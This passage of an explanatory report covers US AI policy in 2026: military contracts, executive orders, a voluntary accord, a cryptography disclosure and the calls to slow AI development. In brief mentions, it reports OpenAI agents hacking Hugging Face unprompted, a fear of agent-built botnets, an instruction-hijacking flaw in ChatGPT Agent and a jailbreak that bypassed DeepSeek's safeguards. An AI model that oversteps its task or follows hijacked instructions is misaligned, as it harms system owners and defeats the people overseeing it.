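OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military work on the night of Hegseth's deadline. The contract language it published lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and runs the models only in the cloud, which makes them harder to put inside a weapon.

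Critics said the first version left room for domestic surveillance. Within three days Altman announced an amendment under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The amendment also covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the department to offer every company the same terms.

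In his leaked message to employees about the dispute, Amodei also dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". That label was too harsh for the amended surveillance clause, which is at least as specific as Anthropic's own limit. It was fairer on weapons, where OpenAI mostly promised that the department would follow existing rules.

xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work earlier the same week and announced no exceptions. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported. The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

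| Company | General permission | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the department refused these terms) | Most lawful uses | No mass surveillance of Americans | No fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Human control where existing rules require it |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate oversight | Not without appropriate oversight |
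| xAI | All lawful uses | No published limit | No published limit |

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter that asked their companies to keep the same two limits, and some filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement. Hundreds of Google employees also asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. A similar protest in 2018 had led Google to let a military contract lapse, but this time the company signed an agreement. Employees and other critics probably helped bring about OpenAI's amendment, although neither company gave up its agreement.

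Competition among the companies weakened each one's bargaining position. Hegseth could tell Amodei that other suppliers were available, and within days one of them had signed. If all four had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, use less capable models or try to compel a company to cooperate.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that elected officials, not Amodei, should decide how the country defends itself. An officer also needs to know before an operation begins that a tool will be available. Michael said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. That would work poorly during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a company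 may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. If every supplier added its own exceptions, private contracts would shape much of American defense policy.

Anthropic's best argument is that an elected government's authority over its own forces does not entitle it to any product on any terms. A company may decline to sell for a use it thinks is wrong, just as a person may decline to work on a weapon. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Limiting use to what is lawful is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive branch writes many of the rules on weapons and interprets surveillance law partly in secret.

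These two arguments are largely compatible. If the department cannot accept Anthropic's terms, it can buy from another supplier, and neither side has to give up its principles. Thayer's point supports that outcome, and perhaps also keeping Claude out of other contractors' military products, which is roughly what the surviving designation does, but not Hegseth's order that a company selling boots to the army must stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly accepted that Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's reliability but found serious legal problems in what Trump and Hegseth did.

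Congress could settle the underlying question by passing laws on autonomous weapons and on the government's purchase of personal data. Such laws would bind every supplier and every administration.

### Whom the limits protect

Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its refusal is some of the best evidence that a mission changed a company's conduct, because Hegseth had specified the penalty in advance. The refusal also had commercial benefits, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart two days later and many of Anthropic's employees had joined because of its stance on safety. But Amodei could not have counted on new customers to replace billions of dollars in lost revenue, so commercial motives alone do not convincingly explain the decision.

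Anthropic's mission concerns humanity, but its surveillance limit covers only Americans. Amodei wrote that he supports AI for "lawful foreign intelligence". Under the terms he offered, the Pentagon could have used Claude to analyze the phone records of an entire foreign city, if American law allowed it. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but his concern about assembling scattered data into a picture of someone's life applies equally to people outside the United States. Anthropic's limit repeats a distinction in American law, which protects Americans from American spying much more than it protects foreigners.

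Anthropic can reply that spying on hostile armies and terrorists saves lives, including foreign ones, and that no intelligence agency would buy a tool it could use only at home. This justifies foreign intelligence work, but not the mass surveillance of ordinary people abroad. Anthropic could have excluded that surveillance too. The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected the broader limit, but it also rejected the narrower one.

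The weapons limit does more for people outside the United States, since they are the most likely to die if an American weapon selects the wrong target. But Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense, so he might accept them once they are reliable and have proper oversight. The limit also still lets the military use Claude to help plan an attack that a human approves. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei has said Anthropic never objected to any particular operation.

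OpenAI has the same gap, and its promises make it more obvious. It said publicly in 2026 that it would not let its models enable mass surveillance anywhere, but the surveillance clause in its Pentagon contract protects only "U.S. persons and nationals".

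## Testing, safety pledges and advance notice to Washington in 2026

In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, other federal officials took a close interest in its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public. In the company's tests, the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser, and it could often write the code to exploit them. Anthropic first gave access to a few dozen companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

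Anthropic chose to hold the model back, but the government soon tried to influence who could use it. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the model. According to The Wall Street Journal, White House officials then opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access. They worried about security, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve new users without slowing the government's own work. The government had this second concern even though it had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products two months earlier.

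Mythos gave an administration that disliked AI rules a reason to want some oversight. A tool that can break into banks and power companies is a familiar security problem, so officials could act on it without accepting any theory about AI escaping human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

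### The order Trump called off, then signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, and the White House had invited top AI executives to attend (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He called off the signing hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes this to concerns that David Sacks reportedly raised, though he had already left his post as White House AI adviser. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

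Trump signed a version of the executive order privately on 2 June. Accounts differ on how much it had changed from earlier drafts. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, which the signed order cut to about a month. But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The accounts can both be right if the 90 days came from an older draft, or if the review period was one of the few changes. A cut of about 60 days would matter a lot to companies that release a new model every few months.

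### What the order requires

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the official text, which is only three pages long.

- **Section 1** gives the purpose. Trump credited America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation" and promised an "America First cybersecurity effort". He did not mention allies.
- **Section 2** deals with defending computer networks. The Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 30 days to make this a priority. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and willing companies find software flaws and distribute repairs.
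- **Section 3(a)** gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- **Section 3(b)** told officials to design a voluntary framework in the same period. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.
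- **Section 3(c)** states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.
- **Section 4** tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.
- **Section 5** preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. It also prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order.

Only hacking ability determines whether the order covers a model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although Anthropic had warned the White House about that kind of ability in March 2025. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check where the NSA sets the threshold.

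The government can have early access to a model for up to 30 days before the company plans to give it to other trusted partners, though a company could offer only a week. If a company intends to let banks use a model from 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The public release might come months later, so officials could have much longer than 30 days to prepare for it.

The choice of the NSA is easy to defend because few organizations know more about breaking into computers, but the agency also spies on foreign communications and so has a use for the abilities it assesses. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Foreign governments might reasonably suspect that early access helps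 the NSA attack their networks as well as defend American ones. Foreigners can still benefit from the clearinghouse, because companies that fix their software usually send the fix to customers everywhere.

### How voluntary is it?

The promise in Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 leaves their other powers intact, including export controls. The Commerce Department used export controls in the same month, and its restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that episode affects companies' willingness to comply with the order. After seeing a rival lose its best products, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

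By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a proposed law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. Requiring such approval is the opposite of the policy in Section 3(c). If they are right, the companies have the burdens of a licensing system without its protections, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in June.

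Supporters of the order can answer that an informal arrangement is quicker to set up and easier to correct than a law. BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a way to protect infrastructure while keeping the American lead. But the Congressional Research Service warned that a major developer could decline to take part and that officials might have too little time to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many models on federal systems would also create a target for thieves. Trump provided no new money for the framework.

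### CAISI's agreements

The Commerce Department was already testing models before the June order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where CAISI is based, examine their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. In the June order, however, Trump gave the main decision to the NSA and listed NIST only as one of the agencies to consult.

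According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI's instructions could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testers catch things a capable company misses, though it concerns an ordinary security hole, not the kind of danger that Mythos raised.

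Outsiders know about those flaws because OpenAI chose to publish them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has been more open about Chinese products. In September 2025 it reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. That information could help people choosing an AI model in Nairobi or Lima, but regular public results for every leading model, including American ones that do badly, would help them more.

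### The lunch of 29 September

Trump hosted AI industry leaders for lunch at the White House on 29 September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang among the executives who attended. Amodei's presence was the most surprising, because an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic four days earlier and Trump had mocked Amodei online that month. But the two had eaten dinner together two days before the lunch, so the President was willing to deal with Amodei while the government fought his company in court.

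At the lunch, Trump praised the companies' willingness to regulate themselves, and Amodei brought up safety. Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

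Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. These are standard terms in corporate governance:

- Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check that its staff and systems do what they should. For an AI developer, they might include a rule that nobody can release a model until a safety team has signed off on the tests.
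- An audit is a check by someone who did not do the work, either another department or an outside firm.
- Board oversight means that directors receive reports on the risks and answer for how the company handles them.

These duties concern how a company manages itself, and a company could fulfill all of them while building something dangerous. They could still help, since many corporate disasters begin with a warning that never reaches the directors. How much they help depends on the exact wording, which people need to read before they can hold a company to it. The White House still had not posted the accord on its website by the evening of 5 October, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running record of official statements.

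Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). A moral obligation gives nobody a right to sue, and the agreement, like the promises Biden obtained in 2023, carries no penalty. It is much weaker than Amodei's June proposal to give the government power to block dangerous models.

The lunch let Trump tell voters worried about AI that he had acted, without passing a law that might slow the companies down. It also gave the companies public support for self-regulation five weeks before an election in which AI was a prominent issue. In a television interview that aired on 8 November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country "in a deep second position". This suggests he judges safety measures partly by their effect on the race with China.

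### From a moral duty to a deadline

Over the next two months, the administration began to set up some means of enforcing the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's research chief, the post Emil Michael held when he negotiated with Anthropic. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

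Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the Justice Department set up its own task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the department's main link to Clayton's group. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider such programs when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek.

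In the nine-page memo, the department cited the accord and called for rigorous controls to make sure that AI works as planned and that companies find and fix problems quickly, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. The department also said it would not become a "general regulator" of AI, so breaking the accord is still not a crime. But if a company's model helps someone commit fraud and prosecutors investigate the company, weak controls could count against it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that advertises its commitment to the accord while ignoring it. Neither agency appears to have tried either approach yet.

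The clearest new demand came in the first week of December, when the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers about four weeks, until 31 December, to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported. It was too early to say whether the companies had complied, and a signed contract would reveal little about the quality of the audit, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one or restrict what it sees. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, so Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect and discipline those that audit listed companies, but no federal body does this for AI auditors.

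Some members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with binding law. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the compromise senators were discussing in September.

| Arrangement | Who examines the models | Power to block a release |
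|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Government testers | None |
| June 2026 order | NSA and other agencies, if the company agrees | None under the order itself |
| September 2026 accord | The company and its auditors | The company's own |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government must approve each release |
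| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long at the current pace of AI progress.

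### What "Super Intelligence" means in law

The executive order that Trump signed on the day of the lunch, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, uses the term for much more than AI far beyond human ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which applies the term to the technologies that an existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The order's definition therefore includes a bank's fraud detector and a program that recommends films.

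Some of the confusion arises because the order has two parts. It borrows that definition for immediate use, and it gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Until Congress passes such a law, the order changes the name but not the legal meaning. Wiley, a Washington law firm, confirms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts also stay as they are.

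Kratsios's draft was due on 28 November. No version appears to have become public by early December, and the order requires him to send it only to the President. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that, from January, Congress would not use the new name for AI in general. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already ordered state agencies to keep the old name.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, although Giella found both names on the State and Energy Departments' websites. According to Inside the Suits, the federal site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and not at all by 29 October. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. In December, he said the technology "might be too super" at times and needed a little care.

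Dickey warned in *AI by any other name?* that the new name may force companies to manage two vocabularies, because federal documents will use one term and state laws and contracts the other. The name also complicates the debate over whether anyone should build AI far beyond human ability. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December for a ban on superintelligence, a term that, as the government uses it, also covers spam filters.

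### Who should hear first about a danger to everyone

By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a danger that neither the June order nor the accord is well suited to address. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, they did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

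Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Hashim and colleagues linked this advice to the companies' disclosures. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US government and confirmed that it was valid and involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the work did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

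There are good reasons to tell Washington first about a mathematical weakness in a shared algorithm. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to send out a repair. A shared algorithm has no single maker to tell, and millions of organizations may have to replace it themselves. Announcing the details would show criminals where to look. The US government has mathematicians who can check the finding, writes standards that much of the world uses, and can brief its allies quickly.

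But people in every country rely on the same cryptography, and the American government has a conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that knows about a weakness can read messages that foreigners still think are secure. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. Someone stole and published the tool it had built to exploit the flaw, and in 2017 attackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. The NSA's advice in December shows that it treated the new weaknesses as a danger to American networks, but that doesn't rule out using them against other countries' networks in the meantime.

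How long the companies should keep the details secret depends partly on how soon someone else will find the weaknesses. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third developer with a strong enough model, including one in China, probably could too. If another developer is likely to find them within months, secrecy protects people only briefly, and governments that haven't been told lose time they need. If finding them took something that only these two companies have, keeping the details secret for longer is safer. Outsiders cannot judge which is the case without knowing more about the methods.

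Neither company's mission suggests that Americans should hear first. But an American company that briefed foreign agencies before its own government might break export rules, and would risk retaliation from an administration that had already restricted Anthropic's models that year. A company could compromise by telling Washington and several other countries' cybersecurity agencies at the same time, then publishing the names of the affected algorithms on a fixed date while withholding the methods. Choosing which governments to include would be hard, since many have spies who would like the information.

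The companies did tell everyone that the newer standards are still sound. This is useful because a hospital in Peru, for example, can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, if it has the money and the engineers. With the names of the affected algorithms, it would also know which systems to replace first.

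## The call for a slowdown and the appeal to the United Nations

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for slower AI development and international rules for AI, both of which Trump opposed. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

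In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but they did not yet ask any company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

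### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he did not ask them to stop training. He wanted each company to take enough time to make its models safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that it had.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could leave people unable to understand or control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him that a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is very uncertain,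 but people can check it by September 2027.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier AI company gives a team of outsiders, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
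2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

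This was a large change of mind. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, pointed out that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel also called Anthropic's commitments modest. That seems fair because, although evaluators can reveal whether Anthropic follows its safety rules, Anthropic did not promise to slow down by any particular amount.

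Evaluators would matter more if rivals agreed on a common pace. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, both teams are better off if both choose total safety, but each can then gain by secretly reducing its safety, so an agreement needs inspectors. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The media scholar Dave Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). METR cannot impose penalties, though Anthropic's evaluators may publish their findings.

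### Which executives agreed

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He had explained his reasons on a podcast in July, saying society might need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Axios reported that the Hugging Face incident had also led OpenAI to pause its model training.

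Elon Musk wrote only, "Dario is right." In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he founded xAI the same year, so his support is weak evidence of what his company will do.

Jensen Huang called the fears overblown, and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed a slowdown. Both had business reasons. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train new models, and Meta was trying to catch up with the leading laboratories, which a slowdown would make harder. The same scrutiny applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which a slowdown would hurt less than most companies because they were already ahead.

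### Trump's "hoax" post

Trump answered on Truth Social, his social network. He called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. He added that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) read this as an apparent hint at penalties.

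Amodei had good reason to take Trump's post as a threat, since the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic and restricted two of its models. Trump may instead have meant that the government already had enough power over AI companies, so nobody needed new rules. In August, Judge Rita Lin had ruled that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, so any prosecution that followed the post would probably have faced the same objection. An executive with less money for lawyers might have stopped talking about safety.

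### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se" and will not consider any justification for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

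AI companies compete largely by improving their models. An agreement to improve them more slowly therefore looks much like an agreement to limit output, and it may violate antitrust law even if the companies mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would endanger public safety. A company that breaks antitrust law can owe its customers three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, the companies could owe $720 million.

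The law still leaves the companies several options:

- Each company can slow down on its own.
- Rivals can jointly ask the government for a law that slows all of them.
- They can probably share information about dangerous flaws and ways to test for them, since this does little to reduce competition.

Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead (2025) was less confident, and warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. A writer in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A later Lawfare article acknowledged that a coordinated pause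 is the hardest case.

Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let rivals hold certain conversations about safety without breaking the law. The government would not have to take part. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei and Altman may both have been right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably exchange warnings about dangerous behavior without a waiver, but agreeing on how fast to improve their models is much riskier.

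On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had harmed paying customers by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and asked for triple damages and a court order ending the agreement. They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. The subscribers relied on public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses, and alleged that the companies had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an illegal agreement. They treated Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance, and cited the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

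The case has obvious weaknesses. "Dario is right" is an opinion, not a promise to slow down, and plaintiffs need more than similar public statements to prove an agreement. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies released new models within days of calling for a slower pace. Those releases make it hard for customers to show that they lost anything, and give critics reason to doubt that the companies slowed down at all.

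The administration did not welcome the request for a waiver. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. In his view, they wanted barriers against new competitors. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration later used that term for the companies' bid. Some critics of the President agreed with him on this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

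How much an exemption would protect the companies from competition depends on how broad it is. An exemption that covered only safety standards, with a government official present and the minutes published, would do little, while one that let the companies set release dates together could do a lot. European officials could still object to an arrangement with a U.S. exemption, because the companies also sell to Europeans. The European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and its only comparable protection for agreements on standards covers sustainability, according to Constantin.

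### A "globalist scheme" and the Security Council

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected a global attempt to regulate AI, calling such proposals a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said the people who had warned about global warming were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". He also said that the United States was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

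The next afternoon Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, Altman in person and Amodei by video. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman warned that people "could lose control of the future to AI", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

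Their requests were more limited than these warnings might suggest. Altman asked for three things, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

- common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are
- a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying AI incidents
- secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts can share new threats

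Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify what frontier models can do, and for common standards in testing for misuse and loss of control. Neither man asked the Council to limit the pace of AI development or create an agency that could overrule a national government.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He instead offered allies and partners access, saying the United States wanted them to "share in the benefits of this technology", Borenstein and Peltz reported.

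The other governments' positions in the table come mostly from Xinhua's Chinese-language report, and Britain's G20 plan comes from Borenstein and Peltz. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so it reliably reports the official Chinese position but may not treat every speaker equally.

| Country | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| France | Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot | AI should advance only as fast as people's ability to understand and control its risks. Countries should write rules together within the UN and create a global governance mechanism. |
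| Britain | Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent. Britain will seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. |
| China | Ambassador Fu Cong | Countries should cooperate more closely, give development and security equal weight, and direct AI toward the benefit of humanity. |
| Russia | The deputy ambassador | Each country should decide on its own controls. International talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus. |

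Miliband responded most directly to the executives, saying they were right to tell governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". Fu's language was closer to the companies' mission statements than Kratsios's was, but it committed China to very little. Roytburg reported that before the Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, and that neither the United States nor China joined them.

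The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, as can China, Russia, France and Britain. The Council therefore could not make the executives' requests binding while Trump opposed them. The requests could still influence European governments, the G20 and the incoming Congress.

The administration had serious reasons to refuse. A global regulator would give China and Russia influence over American technology, and neither government publishes enough for outsiders to check whether it obeys. Amodei had argued in January that autocracies would not stop. He also acknowledged in his essay that delay does harm, describing how his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI can find such cures, slowing it down by a year will mean more deaths in every country. This is an argument against a strict global pause, but it is much weaker against shared incident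 reports or common tests, which would slow development very little.

### Mission or self-interest?

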